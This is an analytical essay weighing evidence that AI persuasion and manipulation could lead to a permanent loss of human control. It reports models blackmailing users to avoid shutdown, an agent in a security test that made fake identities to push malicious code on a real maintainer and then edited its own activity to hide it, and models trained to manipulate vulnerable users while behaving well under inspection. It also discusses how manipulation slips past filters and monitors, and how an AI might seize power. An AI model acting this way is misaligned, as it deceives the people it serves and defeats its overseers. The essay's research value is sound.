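Hugo Mercier thinks such worries underestimate people. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*, he argues that we do not simply believe what we are told, even by prestigious or charismatic speakers. In his view, evolution gave us ways to judge whom to trust and what to believe, because anyone who believed everything would have been easy to exploit.

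Mercier's main historical evidence is that attempts to persuade whole populations usually fail. *Not Born Yesterday*, the University of New England's summary of a talk he gave, mentions examples from Nazi propaganda to American presidential campaigns. He also denies that strange beliefs, such as that the Earth is flat, spread because people are gullible. If he is right, a would-be manipulator has to overcome people's natural wariness of anyone who may not have their interests at heart, and better arguments will not necessarily do that.

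One reply to the view that people are not easily swayed is that they evolved in a very different world. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* accepts that the failures of modern propaganda offer some support for this view, but points out that our ancestors did not live among competing strangers who sent them messages through mass media, so the success or failure of propaganda today reveals little about how our abilities to persuade and deceive evolved. Another difficulty for the view is that people judge a speaker partly by who he seems to be. Freethink's *Hugo Mercier says we’ve been misinformed about misinformation* notes that online scammers can easily adopt a more trustworthy identity, and an AI system could do the same.

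A stronger reply is that a propaganda poster gives everyone the same message, while a chatbot can ask a sceptic about her objections and respond to them. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations with a model were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. The failure of past campaigns is therefore limited evidence about how persuasive a chatbot could be.

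The experiments on false answers partly support Mercier. People resisted more when they were confident of a correct answer, and they became warier once they saw that an adviser had been wrong. But when nobody confirmed their suspicions, they continued to follow an adviser that had misled them four times in a row. Mercier could fairly reply that these participants had little reason to be suspicious and nothing to lose. The defences he describes may work best when a mistake would have serious consequences, and few of the experiments tested this.

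Even if people are easier to persuade than Mercier thinks, there may be a limit to how far even the most skilled persuader can move them. Hackenburg and colleagues noted in 2025 that influential theories of communication imply hard psychological limits of this kind. They also estimated that an AI combining the best model, training and instructions they had tested would move people by 15.9 points. The newer models in the 2026 study moved people by about 13 points. The experiments are not directly comparable, but they provide no evidence that AI's ability to persuade has improved as quickly as its ability to complete long tasks.

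The importance of information also suggests a limit on how persuasive AI can be. In the 2026 study, AI gained about 4 points when it made 37 claims instead of 12, roughly three times as many. If each further tripling added the same amount, gaining another 4 points would take about 110 claims, or one every eight seconds in a 14-minute conversation. Most people can't take in claims that fast, let alone check them.

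People who doubt that there is a ceiling on AI persuasion can point out that AI has already outperformed the best human debaters, whose performance was an obvious candidate for the ceiling. AI may also find other ways to persuade once extra information stops helping. A limit on persuasion in one conversation with a stranger need not apply to a relationship that lasts for years. The existing evidence makes a low ceiling plausible for short text conversations about politics, but we can infer little from it about other settings or topics.

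### Moving someone against their own interests

Premise 4 has a weak version and a strong one. The weak version is that AI can shift the opinions and small choices of many people, and the experiments provide good evidence for this. The strong version is that AI can reliably get a particular person to do something that is bad for her, such as handing over a password she has a duty to protect. The argument about catastrophe sometimes depends on the strong version, particularly when the target is one of the few people who can switch a system off.

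The donation experiment does not show this. Giving 20 pence to a well-known charity costs little, and many donors would be glad to have done it. The quiz comes closer, because the persuader made people poorer by misleading them. But the sums were small, and the quiz takers were trying to answer correctly, so they were mistaken about the facts and did not knowingly act against their interests. Changing people's beliefs also may not change what they do. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on actions could be unrelated, and they accept that their results may not apply when more is at stake.

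Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would have no meaningful advantage over trained humans in this situation. AI's victory over the debaters makes their prediction look less likely to hold, but does not refute it.

A controlled version of Yudkowsky's gatekeeper game could test how far AI can change what people do. Participants would each receive a sum that mattered to them, perhaps £500, and would keep it only if they refused to unlock a file for two weeks. Nobody except the persuader would gain if they gave in, so they could not be doing it out of charity. Researchers would randomly assign them to an AI, an experienced human negotiator, or a single plain message asking them to unlock the file. One group would know what the persuader wanted and another would have to work it out, which would separate the effect of persuasion from that of a hidden aim. At the end, the researchers would explain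 everything and ask participants whether they stood by their choice.

If the AI succeeded much more often than the negotiator, and most of those who gave in regretted it, that would be strong evidence against the sceptical prediction. If almost everyone refused all three, AI's lead on policy questions would look much less alarming. The experiment might make people seem easier to persuade than a real gatekeeper would be. An ethics committee would probably insist on repaying the losses, and participants who guessed this would have less reason to resist. A real gatekeeper also has training, and colleagues she can ask for a second opinion.

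An AI that rarely persuades people could still succeed by trying many of them. If it had a 2% chance of persuading each gatekeeper, and any one of 100 gatekeepers could grant the same access, the chance that at least one would give in would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. This assumes that the gatekeepers decide independently and that those who refuse don't warn anyone.

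## Do AI systems manipulate people unprompted, and do people notice?

A gatekeeper who recognises that an AI is manipulating her can refuse and warn the other 99. Premise 5 is that AI systems can influence people without the targets, or anyone who could stop the AI, recognising it. The persuasion contests do little to test this, but other experiments have examined how often models manipulate people without being told to, and how often people notice.

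### A covert goal, with and without instructions to manipulate

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the public policy studies, participants considered a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in the health studies, they chose between two invented food supplements.

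About a third of the participants read cards that argued for one side. The rest talked to the model, which had a covert goal of persuading them to take one side. The researchers also told the model to use specific manipulative tactics on half of these people. For the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a small bonus.

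The researchers measured how often the model attempted manipulation (propensity) separately from how far people's beliefs or actions changed (efficacy). To measure propensity, they had a second AI model check the responses in the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses when the first model was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal.

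The researchers had given the model a side to argue for, so even the 8.8% was not entirely spontaneous. They also ran simulated conversations in which an AI played the participant. When the model only had to help this simulated person decide, manipulative cues appeared in 1.9% of its responses. The rate was 22.3% when the model had a covert goal and 64.5% when it was told to manipulate. The simulations produced more cues than real conversations did, so these figures are probably too high for real users. But they suggest that a model rarely manipulates anyone when it has no outcome to achieve, and that giving it one is enough to make manipulation more common.

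All of these rates depend on the AI judge. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but on difficult cases it agreed with ordinary human raters only 57% of the time. Experts agreed slightly more with the AI than with those raters. The difference between 30.3% and 8.8% is large enough that a good deal of error would not erase it, but neither number is precise.

The next table covers only people who started out on the opposite side from the one the cards or the model favoured. It shows efficacy as the share who switched.

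| Subject | Read cards | Talked to a model with a covert goal | Talked to a model also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On public policy, the model persuaded more people than the cards did, but the difference between 46% and 49% was not statistically significant. The model had used manipulative cues more than three times as often for no clear gain. Instructions to manipulate did make a difference in health, and in finance they led more people to strengthen a view they already held. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so it is unclear whether the cues caused these gains.

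The effects on people's actions were smaller. In finance, about 60% of people who had talked to the model staked bonus money on their chosen investments, compared with 52% of those who had read cards. On policy, about 15% of people who had talked to the model gave money to a campaign, compared with 12% of those who had read cards, a difference that could be due to chance. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so a test in one country may not predict what happens in another.

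Some tactics may have backfired. People were less likely to be persuaded when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it turned them against a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and a model might appeal to fear because a conversation is already going badly.

### Why counting tactics is a poor defence

Judging by the policy conversations, a filter that blocked every response containing a manipulative cue would remove the crudest messages but leave most of the influence intact. A model can persuade people by choosing which facts to mention, as in the Friday list of failed contracts, where every item was true. A filter that looks for threats and false promises would not block that list.

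An isolated cue is also weak evidence of a covert goal. If one response in 1,000 came from a model with a covert goal, then at the rates from the simulated conversations, a million responses would include about 223 with a cue from models with a covert goal and about 19,000 with a cue from models without one. Only about 1% of the responses with a cue would come from a model with a covert goal.

A developer who can compare whole systems can detect manipulation much more easily than a single user, who never sees the pattern across many responses. In 1,000 responses from each system, one would produce about 223 with cues and the other about 19, a difference the developer would easily notice. But this advantage shrinks if the system manipulates only a small share of its users.

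### Learning to single out susceptible users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) showed how training could produce such a system. Williams and Carroll trained language models on feedback from simulated users, like the thumbs-up ratings in a chatbot, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

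An inspector who read 20 randomly chosen conversations with such a model would have a 67% chance of seeing no vulnerable users, and would then probably conclude the model was safe. With 100 conversations, the chance would still be 13%. The model could pass this inspection without planning to deceive anyone, because behaving well towards most users also earns approval. This is close to what Karnofsky feared from rewarding approval, although Williams and Carroll simulated their users and chose how susceptible to make them. Real people's weaknesses may be harder for a model to identify.

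A related problem has since occurred in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew an update after the chatbot began to excessively validate users' harmful or delusional statements, as Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) mention in *AI Watchdog*. Testing before release had not prevented the problem, but the company noticed and reversed it. A model that behaved this way with only a few users would have been harder to catch.

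### Simulated blackmail, and training against it

In 2025 Anthropic reported tests that put AI models from several companies in invented workplace situations. Some models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down, as Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) recall in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. Blackmail is coercion, so these tests are more relevant to premise 3 than to premise 5.

Anthropic has since trained its models against this behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, training on invented dilemmas brought the blackmail rate of Claude Sonnet 4.5 close to zero. But in situations far from that training, the model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. It had apparently learned to behave well in one kind of test without becoming equally reliable elsewhere.

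The researchers then tried examples in which the AI gives difficult advice about a dilemma it does not face. These produced the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth as much text. They also improved the model's results on a broader assessment of behaviour, which is a better sign than a low score on the blackmail test alone.

This did not solve the problem across the industry. In their 2026 update, Lynch and colleagues describe four other failures in leading models working as autonomous agents: mislabelling, sabotaging code, assisting fraud and coaching whistleblowers. Developers cannot assume that removing one well-known failure will remove others.

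### The agent that pressured a software maintainer

The blackmail victims were fictional, but in July 2026 an AI agent tried to deceive real people who had not agreed to take part in any experiment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had asked agents to solve a cybersecurity challenge (a task such as finding protected data on a simulated network). According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It allowed internet access and turned off the developers' cybersecurity filters to measure the models' full capabilities.

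In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the test. Agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent using Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It looked up the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

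Nobody had told the agent either to deceive people or not to. Some of the instructions contained a mistake that led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the task. The mistake doesn't fully explain its behaviour, because in some runs the agent had all the information it needed and acted the same way. AISI has not established when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed that everything was part of a fictional test.

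Outside experts drew different lessons. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," said Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Human hackers often trick people into helping them, so an agent that learned from their methods might do the same without any lasting goal of its own. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research company Apollo Research, was more worried that similar behaviour keeps appearing at several companies, all of which stand to lose billions from it. Both may be right, since the deception probably served the assigned task and developers still don't know how to prevent it reliably.

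The attempt failed because the maintainer was careful, and AISI said the margin was narrow in several cases. The maintainer could also check whether the code was malicious, regardless of who recommended it. An official who asks an AI for advice on a contract may have nothing comparable to check.

The people running the test were slower to notice. The agents' unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its security team saw unusual network traffic, and stopped the runs within about an hour. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in this and similar incidents was a lack of monitoring. Nobody was watching the test as it ran, so the agent went unnoticed without having to hide from its overseers.

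### Assistants with hidden objectives

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to discuss imaginary decisions with an AI assistant, some about what to buy and others about how to handle an emotional conflict. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, and participants rated the options before and after the conversation.

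One version of the assistant tried to help. A second had a hidden objective of steering people towards a harmful option, and a third had the same kind of objective and a list of psychological tactics. The table shows the results.

| Result | Helpful assistant | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted to a harmful option, financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Shifted to a harmful option, emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
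| Called the assistant helpful, financial | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Called the assistant helpful, emotional | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned signs of hidden influence, financial | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Mentioned signs of hidden influence, emotional | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two financial figures, which would still leave a wide gap. In both kinds of decision, many more people moved towards harmful options when the assistant had a hidden objective, and most of them called the assistant helpful.

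Giving the assistant the list of tactics did not increase these harmful shifts. This fits the policy results from Google DeepMind, where extra manipulation also brought no clear gain. But in financial decisions, about twice as many people mentioned signs of influence when the assistant had the list. To avoid suspicion, a system might do best to behave almost exactly like a good adviser and slant its advice only where it mattered.

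Sabour and colleagues did not directly ask people whether they suspected the assistant, so more of them may have had doubts than the last two rows show. Asking directly would also have been misleading, since the question itself could have made people suspicious.

The Google DeepMind participants in the policy conversations gave the model an average of 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 5 for offering a "balanced and objective perspective", even though its goal was to argue for one side. The average was 3.5 when the model also had instructions to manipulate. People in the health studies rated it only about 2.5, perhaps because they also found it repetitive. If so, concealment depends partly on how naturally a model converses.

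### Recognising manipulation and resisting it

People can recognise manipulation and still give in, as when a shopper knows a sale is a trick but buys the coat anyway. They can also resist manipulation without recognising it, because they are cautious by habit. Experiments with warnings suggest that both happen with AI.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues built AI Watchdog, a browser tool that monitors a conversation for manipulative messages and can warn the user through an animated dog that stays on screen. They asked 150 people to plan a trip and prepare a work presentation with a chatbot that flattered them, favoured certain brands or used other scripted tricks. One group had no help, two learned about the tricks beforehand, and two received warnings during the conversation. In each pair, one group also had to write a response to the tool's prompts.

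Eighty percent of participants never flagged a manipulative message, and the typical participant in every group flagged none. Yet people who received warnings during the conversation, and did not have to write anything, followed 53.7% of the manipulative recommendations, compared with 71.7% in the group without help. None of the other three versions of the help produced a statistically significant reduction. Each group had only about 30 people, so the study could easily have missed a smaller benefit, and the size of the one it found is uncertain.

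Participants who were better at spotting misinformation flagged more messages as manipulative but followed just as much bad advice. Participants most often flagged messages in which the chatbot pretended to have human feelings or experiences. They flagged 14% of these messages and still followed 73.3% of the recommendations that came with them. They flagged only 4% of flattering messages and followed 77% of the recommendations. Flattery may be especially hard to report as manipulation because it is pleasant and because praise is sometimes sincere and deserved.

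More detailed warnings may work better. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that highlights manipulative wording, names the tactic, and explains what hidden aim it might serve. In their main experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a model with a harmful hidden objective. Those who saw the explanations shifted their beliefs 78% less towards that objective than those who did not. They also judged the advice more biased and the model less reliable.

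One participant in an early trial of the interface had felt that the model was pushing them but "didn't know how", and the explanations made that vague unease specific. In the same trial, the model was often so obviously manipulative that people saw no need for help, so Smith and colleagues made its manipulation subtler for the main experiment.

DISARM's 78% can't be compared with AI Watchdog's 18 percentage points, because the first measures changes in belief and the second measures choices. Both results still count against the idea that people are helpless against manipulation. A separate tool can protect people who would not have noticed the manipulation themselves, as long as someone can build one that recognises it.

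That condition is harder to meet outside an experiment. Smith and colleagues gave the model its hidden objective, so they already knew its aim. Someone monitoring a model with an unknown aim would have to infer it, and might see no obvious tactics to infer it from. Too many false warnings could also lead people to ignore warnings or distrust good advice.

### Knowing that a machine wrote it

People might be more resistant if they could tell that a message came from an AI. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, showed 800 Americans two advertisements for an invented phone, one made by people and one by AI. Participants chose the one they preferred and then guessed which an AI had made. Overall, 59.1% preferred the AI advertisement. The share was 50.3% among people who correctly identified it and 71.5% among those who thought a human had made it.

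Meguellati and colleagues interpret the difference as a penalty for being recognised as AI. That may be right, but participants may instead have guessed that an advertisement was made by AI because they disliked it. To find out, researchers would have to label the advertisements at random before participants chose. The guesses were also unreliable, since only 58.4% of participants identified the AI advertisement, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

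Even if the penalty is real, the two advertisements did equally well among people who recognised the AI's work and knew that both were meant to sell them a phone. Knowing a persuader's identity and aim may make people more careful, but it doesn't make a well-made advertisement less attractive. The AI had no clear advantage when the advertisements claimed that supplies or time were limited, a tactic that many participants distrusted whoever used it. People may be better at resisting familiar tricks than at resisting persuasion by machines in general.

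### Long relationships, high stakes and a system's own aims

None of these experiments followed people through months of contact with an AI. Someone who talks to the same companion every day has more chances to notice it contradicting itself, but also more reasons to forgive it. The short experiments give conflicting hints. In the quiz described earlier, Claude became less persuasive with each question. In Sabour and colleagues' emotional scenarios, people seemed slightly more likely to accept harmful advice as they went on, though that trend could easily be chance.

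Participants in these experiments also had little at stake. Sabour and colleagues used imaginary decisions, and the bonuses in the Google DeepMind studies were worth a few dollars. Ethical rules prevent researchers from harming participants' finances or health to test whether they notice manipulation. People might check advice more carefully when a mistake would cost them their savings, as the software maintainer checked the code. But a frightened or overworked person may be more willing to leave a decision to an assistant that has always seemed helpful.

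Finally, in all the experiments on human subjects, researchers gave the AI its aim or scripted its tricks. The agent that approached the software maintainer chose its own methods, but AISI had set its task. Premise 5 matters most for a system with an aim that nobody gave it. Researchers could get closer to that case by asking a model to advise people on whether to keep or replace it, without telling the model which side to take. In half of the trials, they would hide from the model that it was one of the systems under discussion.

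If the model's omissions favoured keeping it only when it had information that its own future was at stake, and its users noticed nothing, that would be much better evidence for premise 5 than the current studies provide. The slant could still come from a bias towards the developer's products. The researchers could test for this by making the replacement a competitor's model in some trials and the same developer's next model in others. A bias towards the developer's products would not explain a slant against the developer's next model.

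## Could influence over people become a permanent loss of human control?

Premise 6 is that an AI system's influence over people can become a permanent loss of human control. A system that slants its advice to avoid being replaced might stay in service for another year, but that falls far short of ending human control. Societies have recovered from propaganda, coups and dictators, so the premise needs an explanation of why they could not recover this time.

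### What would count as permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe possible disasters as chains of steps and ask what could stop each one. In a typical chain, a hazardous process involving AI has real effects, these spread, people fail to intervene, a catastrophe follows, and humanity does not recover. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. They call this a failure-mode analysis, after an engineering method, but they don't estimate the probability of any step.

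An existential catastrophe could take three forms, all of them permanent. Extinction means that no humans are left alive, so a disaster that killed billions but left survivors would not count. In an irreversible collapse, the survivors can never rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people may be numerous and prosperous, but they have lost their influence over where civilisation is going and any realistic way to regain it. A fifty-year dictatorship that is eventually overthrown would not qualify, because the country's people regain control.

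Manipulation leads most directly to disempowerment. To cause extinction, an AI would also need a way to kill people scattered across the whole planet.

Disempowerment does not have to begin with a catastrophe, so Sienicki and Sienicki divide the total risk into two parts:

total risk = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent outcome without a catastrophe)

Q is the chance of avoiding all three permanent outcomes after a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, Q is 90%, and the chance of a permanent outcome without a catastrophe is 3%. The total risk of a permanent outcome is then 1% through a catastrophe plus 3% without one, so someone who prepared only for sudden catastrophes would miss three quarters of the risk.

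To keep control of an AI system in this sense, people need to be able to change its objectives, challenge its decisions and revise the arrangements that gave it authority, but they do not have to supervise its every action. The question for each route below is whether people could still take the power back.

### Winning over a few powerful people

An AI could try to influence a head of government, as in Bengio and colleagues' example of the dictator. It would have to reach the leader often and in private, the leader would have to stay in office, and officials would have to carry out the leader's orders.

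To manipulate a leader, an AI first needs access to her, and aides decide whom she sees and what she reads. An AI that she already uses as an assistant has a large advantage over a human schemer in getting that access. But she probably has other advisers too, and she can ask a system from a different company the same question. A false claim that convinces her also has to survive scrutiny from those advisers and that other system.

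A failed attempt to manipulate a leader might not expose the AI, because a rejected suggestion usually just looks like bad advice. A crude attempt would be riskier for the AI, since the leader could order an investigation and the developer may have a record of the conversation. But a leader who realises that a machine has fooled her may be too embarrassed to tell anyone.

Even complete influence over a leader would be temporary, because leaders die or lose elections. To make the loss of control permanent, the AI would have to use the leader's time in office to make changes that her successors could not reverse, such as putting the army under the command of AI systems.

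### Shifting mass opinion

A chatbot can talk to the public directly, without going through aides. But most of the effect of a single conversation fades within months, so to keep its influence an AI would have to talk to the same people for years, and their attention is limited. Someone who is awake for 16 hours and talks to a chatbot for 20 minutes gives it about 2% of her waking day, while her family, her colleagues and everything else she reads can influence her during the rest.

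Rivals such as political parties and newspapers would also compete for that attention with their own AI systems, and they would soon copy any method that was visibly winning votes. The AI would then need legislatures and courts to cooperate in turning opinion into decisions, which the next election could reverse. Its control would last only if a temporary majority gave up the means of changing its mind, for example by abolishing elections.

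A campaign on this scale would leave evidence in millions of conversations, and researchers could compare what the system told different people. They would probably find the slant eventually but might not discover the aim behind it. A developer could blame biased training data and retrain the model, which would end the campaign without anyone learning its purpose.

### Recruiting many people for small tasks

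An AI could also pay many people to do one harmless-looking task each. One might rent a storage unit, another sign for a delivery, and a third translate a contract. The AI only has to persuade them that the pay is fair, so this route relies much less on premise 4 and much more on premise 5. The plan works only if it can be divided into tasks that look innocent separately, the AI has money, and nobody works out how the tasks fit together.

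Banks can freeze accounts and suppliers keep records of their customers. Investigators may also need only one defector. If each helper independently had a 0.5% chance of reporting something odd, the chance of at least one report would be about 10% with 20 helpers and over 99% with 1,000. Similar arithmetic helped the AI when it had 100 gatekeepers to try, but here each additional helper makes a report more likely.

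However, a helper who knows only that she signed for a parcel can't reveal much. Anyone who coordinated the helpers would be a greater danger to the AI, because they would know more of the plan. Small tasks can supply equipment and information, but they don't give an AI authority over anyone. To gain control, it would have to use those resources to take power by force or to influence people who already had power.

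### Would slightly superhuman talent be enough?

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay, argues that an AI would not need extraordinary powers of persuasion to take over a country. It grew out of a debate with a friend, who compared power to an efficient market because rivals already compete for any easy way of gaining it and people adapt when somebody tries a new trick. In the friend's view, a society pushes back against such attempts, unlike a computer system, which can be hacked from one minute to the next.

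The essay replies that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon took over countries with human abilities, so a somewhat more capable AI should be able to help someone else do the same. The AI could advise several ambitious people at once and put more effort into those who made progress.

One objection is that these men were lucky. The essay answers that Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opportunity, and that an AI could also wait for a crisis. It adds that Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans long before carrying them out, which suggests that their success was not pure luck. But it concedes that most people with such ambitions fail.

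Backing many candidates would help make up for this. If each had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 candidates would give the AI a 63% chance of at least one success. In practice, candidates in the same country would compete for the same office, and exposing one would cast suspicion on the rest.

Rendall and colleagues note that AI systems could also copy themselves until they far outnumbered people. Even a talented politician can be in only one meeting at a time, but copies of one AI could advise every candidate and talk to every voter. This reach could matter more than a small advantage in talent. But copies of the same model are likely to share the same habits, so a method that detects one may detect them all.

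The essay argues that finding followers would be easy, since some people have already wrecked their lives over delusions that developed in conversations with chatbots. It acknowledges that these people are probably more mentally ill than average, but predicts that more capable models will influence a wider range of people. It also suggests that the heads of AI companies would be early targets, because they tend to expect AI to turn out well and their models write software used almost everywhere and talk to nearly a billion people.

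That is the essay's most worrying example, because the head of an AI company has good reason to talk to its models daily. But employees, directors and competitors are watching too, and some employees have resigned and gone public.

Readers raised further doubts. One argued that superhuman persuasion may arrive much later than superhuman mathematics, because evolution has shaped the human mind for persuasion but not for mathematics. Another pointed out that the cult leader Charles Manson controlled his followers with drugs and power games as well as words. A third imagined an AI that was likeable rather than brilliant and helped a few talented people trust each other when they would not normally cooperate. But the same reader had noticed that people with the most useful technical skills seemed unusually resistant to becoming attached to chatbots.

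The historical examples are good evidence that one person can seize a country during a crisis, but weaker evidence that one person can keep control permanently. Hitler ruled for 12 years and Napoleon lost power twice. According to the essay, modern surveillance is likely to make future dictators more secure, but the dictator would hold the power and could turn against the AI that had helped him. The argument also compares the AI with past human leaders, but its competitors would be other AI systems. If every politician had an equally good AI adviser, an AI would gain no advantage from being slightly better than Napoleon.

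### When an AI's gain is our loss

Bales (2024) asks in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* whether humans would necessarily lose power if AI gained it. He distinguishes power over people from the power to do things. A researcher who discovers a cure for cancer becomes rich and gains the power to do many things, but her patients gain too. Arguments that an AI would seek resources are about the power to do things, so they don't by themselves show that anyone else would lose control.

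Bales describes three kinds of disempowerment. Domination is illegitimate power over others, unlike the authority of a coach whose team accepts it. Incapacitation means people can no longer build decent lives. Disenfranchisement means humans have lost their influence over how civilisation develops, and it is closest to what premise 6 describes. Disenfranchised people could still live comfortably. For example, AI systems might leave us most of the Earth and settle the rest of the Milky Way without asking us.

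Bales says an AI does not disenfranchise people if it manipulates what they want and then leaves the decisions to them, although this raises similar issues. They still have the means to choose differently, so the loss of control is permanent only if the AI can keep them from wanting to.

An AI would have reason to control people only if it was strong enough to do so and still either needed their labour or feared their resistance. Bales calls this range of ability the Goldilocks zone. AI systems might pass through it quickly, or it might not exist. An AI beyond it would have little reason to manipulate anyone, but it could still harm us by taking resources we need.

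Even within that range, trade may work better than force. People would resist an AI that attacked them, and if several AI systems were competing, people could ally with some against others. Bales accepts that an AI might gain power over people through economic pressure and social manipulation, but he thinks this needs a separate argument. It would also depend on whether the AI's goal was limited or open-ended.

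Dung's *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* relies on instrumental convergence to argue that a misaligned AI capable of disempowering humanity would try to do so. If Bales is right about trade, some of these systems might do better by leaving us in charge. Bales concludes that radical disempowerment is fairly plausible if AI systems are far more capable than people and have goals without limits, but he considers the arguments for those assumptions speculative.

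### If people hand over control willingly

People might give an AI power because it is useful, so it may not need to manipulate anyone. The biophysicist Gregory Stock, in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, suggests that a superintelligence would have no need to enslave us because we already serve it, though he does not expect doom. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI."

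*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts an open takeover with harms that gradually accumulate and weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. Such a collapse could happen without any manipulation, as could the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

A willing handover of power is not permanent as long as people can reverse it. Manipulation matters most when people would take the power back if they knew the AI's goals. One reader of the essay on slightly superhuman persuasion asked what an AI would do with its new influence if it could not yet run civilisation without us. Another replied that it would convince everyone that the alignment problem was solved, speed up the deployment of robots, and then take over. The second reader added that if the problem really had been solved, events would probably look much the same, except for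 the takeover.

This version needs only one false belief, that the systems are safe, and companies and governments would have strong financial reasons to accept it. No one would have to act against what they saw as their interests. This makes it more plausible than a campaign to win over the whole public, and harder to recognise.

Daniel Kokotajlo has recently argued that AI could gain enough hard power, meaning physical control of things like robot armies, to stop needing human cooperation. If he is right, AI would need to manipulate people only until it had that power. It would not matter that the effects of persuasion fade, because people who later changed their minds could no longer do anything about it.

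How long that takes matters. If it took ten years, developers would test and replace many generations of AI in the meantime, and each new system would have to share the old one's aim or learn to hide one of its own. Robots are also easy to see, so governments could count them and limit what they were allowed to do, even if nobody could be sure whom they would obey.

An AI would probably have advantages other than persuasion. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, list persuasion alongside hacking, drones and robots, and new weapons. They say the break-in at Hugging Face developed much as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. Those are very large exceptions, because premises 2 and 3 are about that kind of conflict and ambition.

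### Four ways humanity might survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, ask how humanity could avoid destruction instead of how AI might cause it. They identify four main ways:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy us.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so powerful.
- Alignment: very powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy us.
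- Oversight: some powerful systems do have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so Cappelen and colleagues multiply the four conditional chances of failure, much as Carlsmith multiplied his claims. They work out the result for several imaginary people:

| Outlook | Technical plateau works | Ban works | Alignment works | Oversight works | Chance of destruction |
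|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Hopes mainly for alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Hopes mainly for a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Four equally good protections would each need at least a 68% chance of working to bring the total below 1%. Cappelen and colleagues therefore think anyone who dismisses the risk must be unreasonably confident. But the inputs are guesses, and the results vary widely depending on them.

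Cappelen and colleagues also use a broader notion of survival than premise 6. They would say that humanity had survived if AI systems took political control but left people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. If that arrangement were permanent, it could still be an existential catastrophe as defined here, so their figures leave out part of the danger from manipulation.

Manipulation could weaken several of the protections at once. World leaders would have to agree that AI is dangerous before they banned it, and a persuasive system could keep them divided. Oversight usually relies at some point on a human, whom the system could mislead. If manipulation cut the moderate optimist's estimate for a ban from 50% to 30%, and for oversight from 50% to 20%, the chance of destruction would rise from 6.25% to 14%. Persuasion could also help us. Cappelen and colleagues mention the suggestion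 that AI systems might convince people to ban further research.

An accident could lead to a ban, as the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. For this to happen, it would have to be clear that an AI caused the accident and that a small change to the system would not have prevented it. A failed attempt at manipulation is unlikely to meet either condition, because it leaves no physical evidence and the developer can promise to retrain the model.

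Safety measures that prevent accidents could also weaken support for stopping AI development. In one scenario from Cappelen and colleagues, a safety measure saves a city in 2030, so nobody sees a reason to stop development, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040. They want more work on turning accidents that occur into support for a ban, but they do not conclude that people should let accidents happen.

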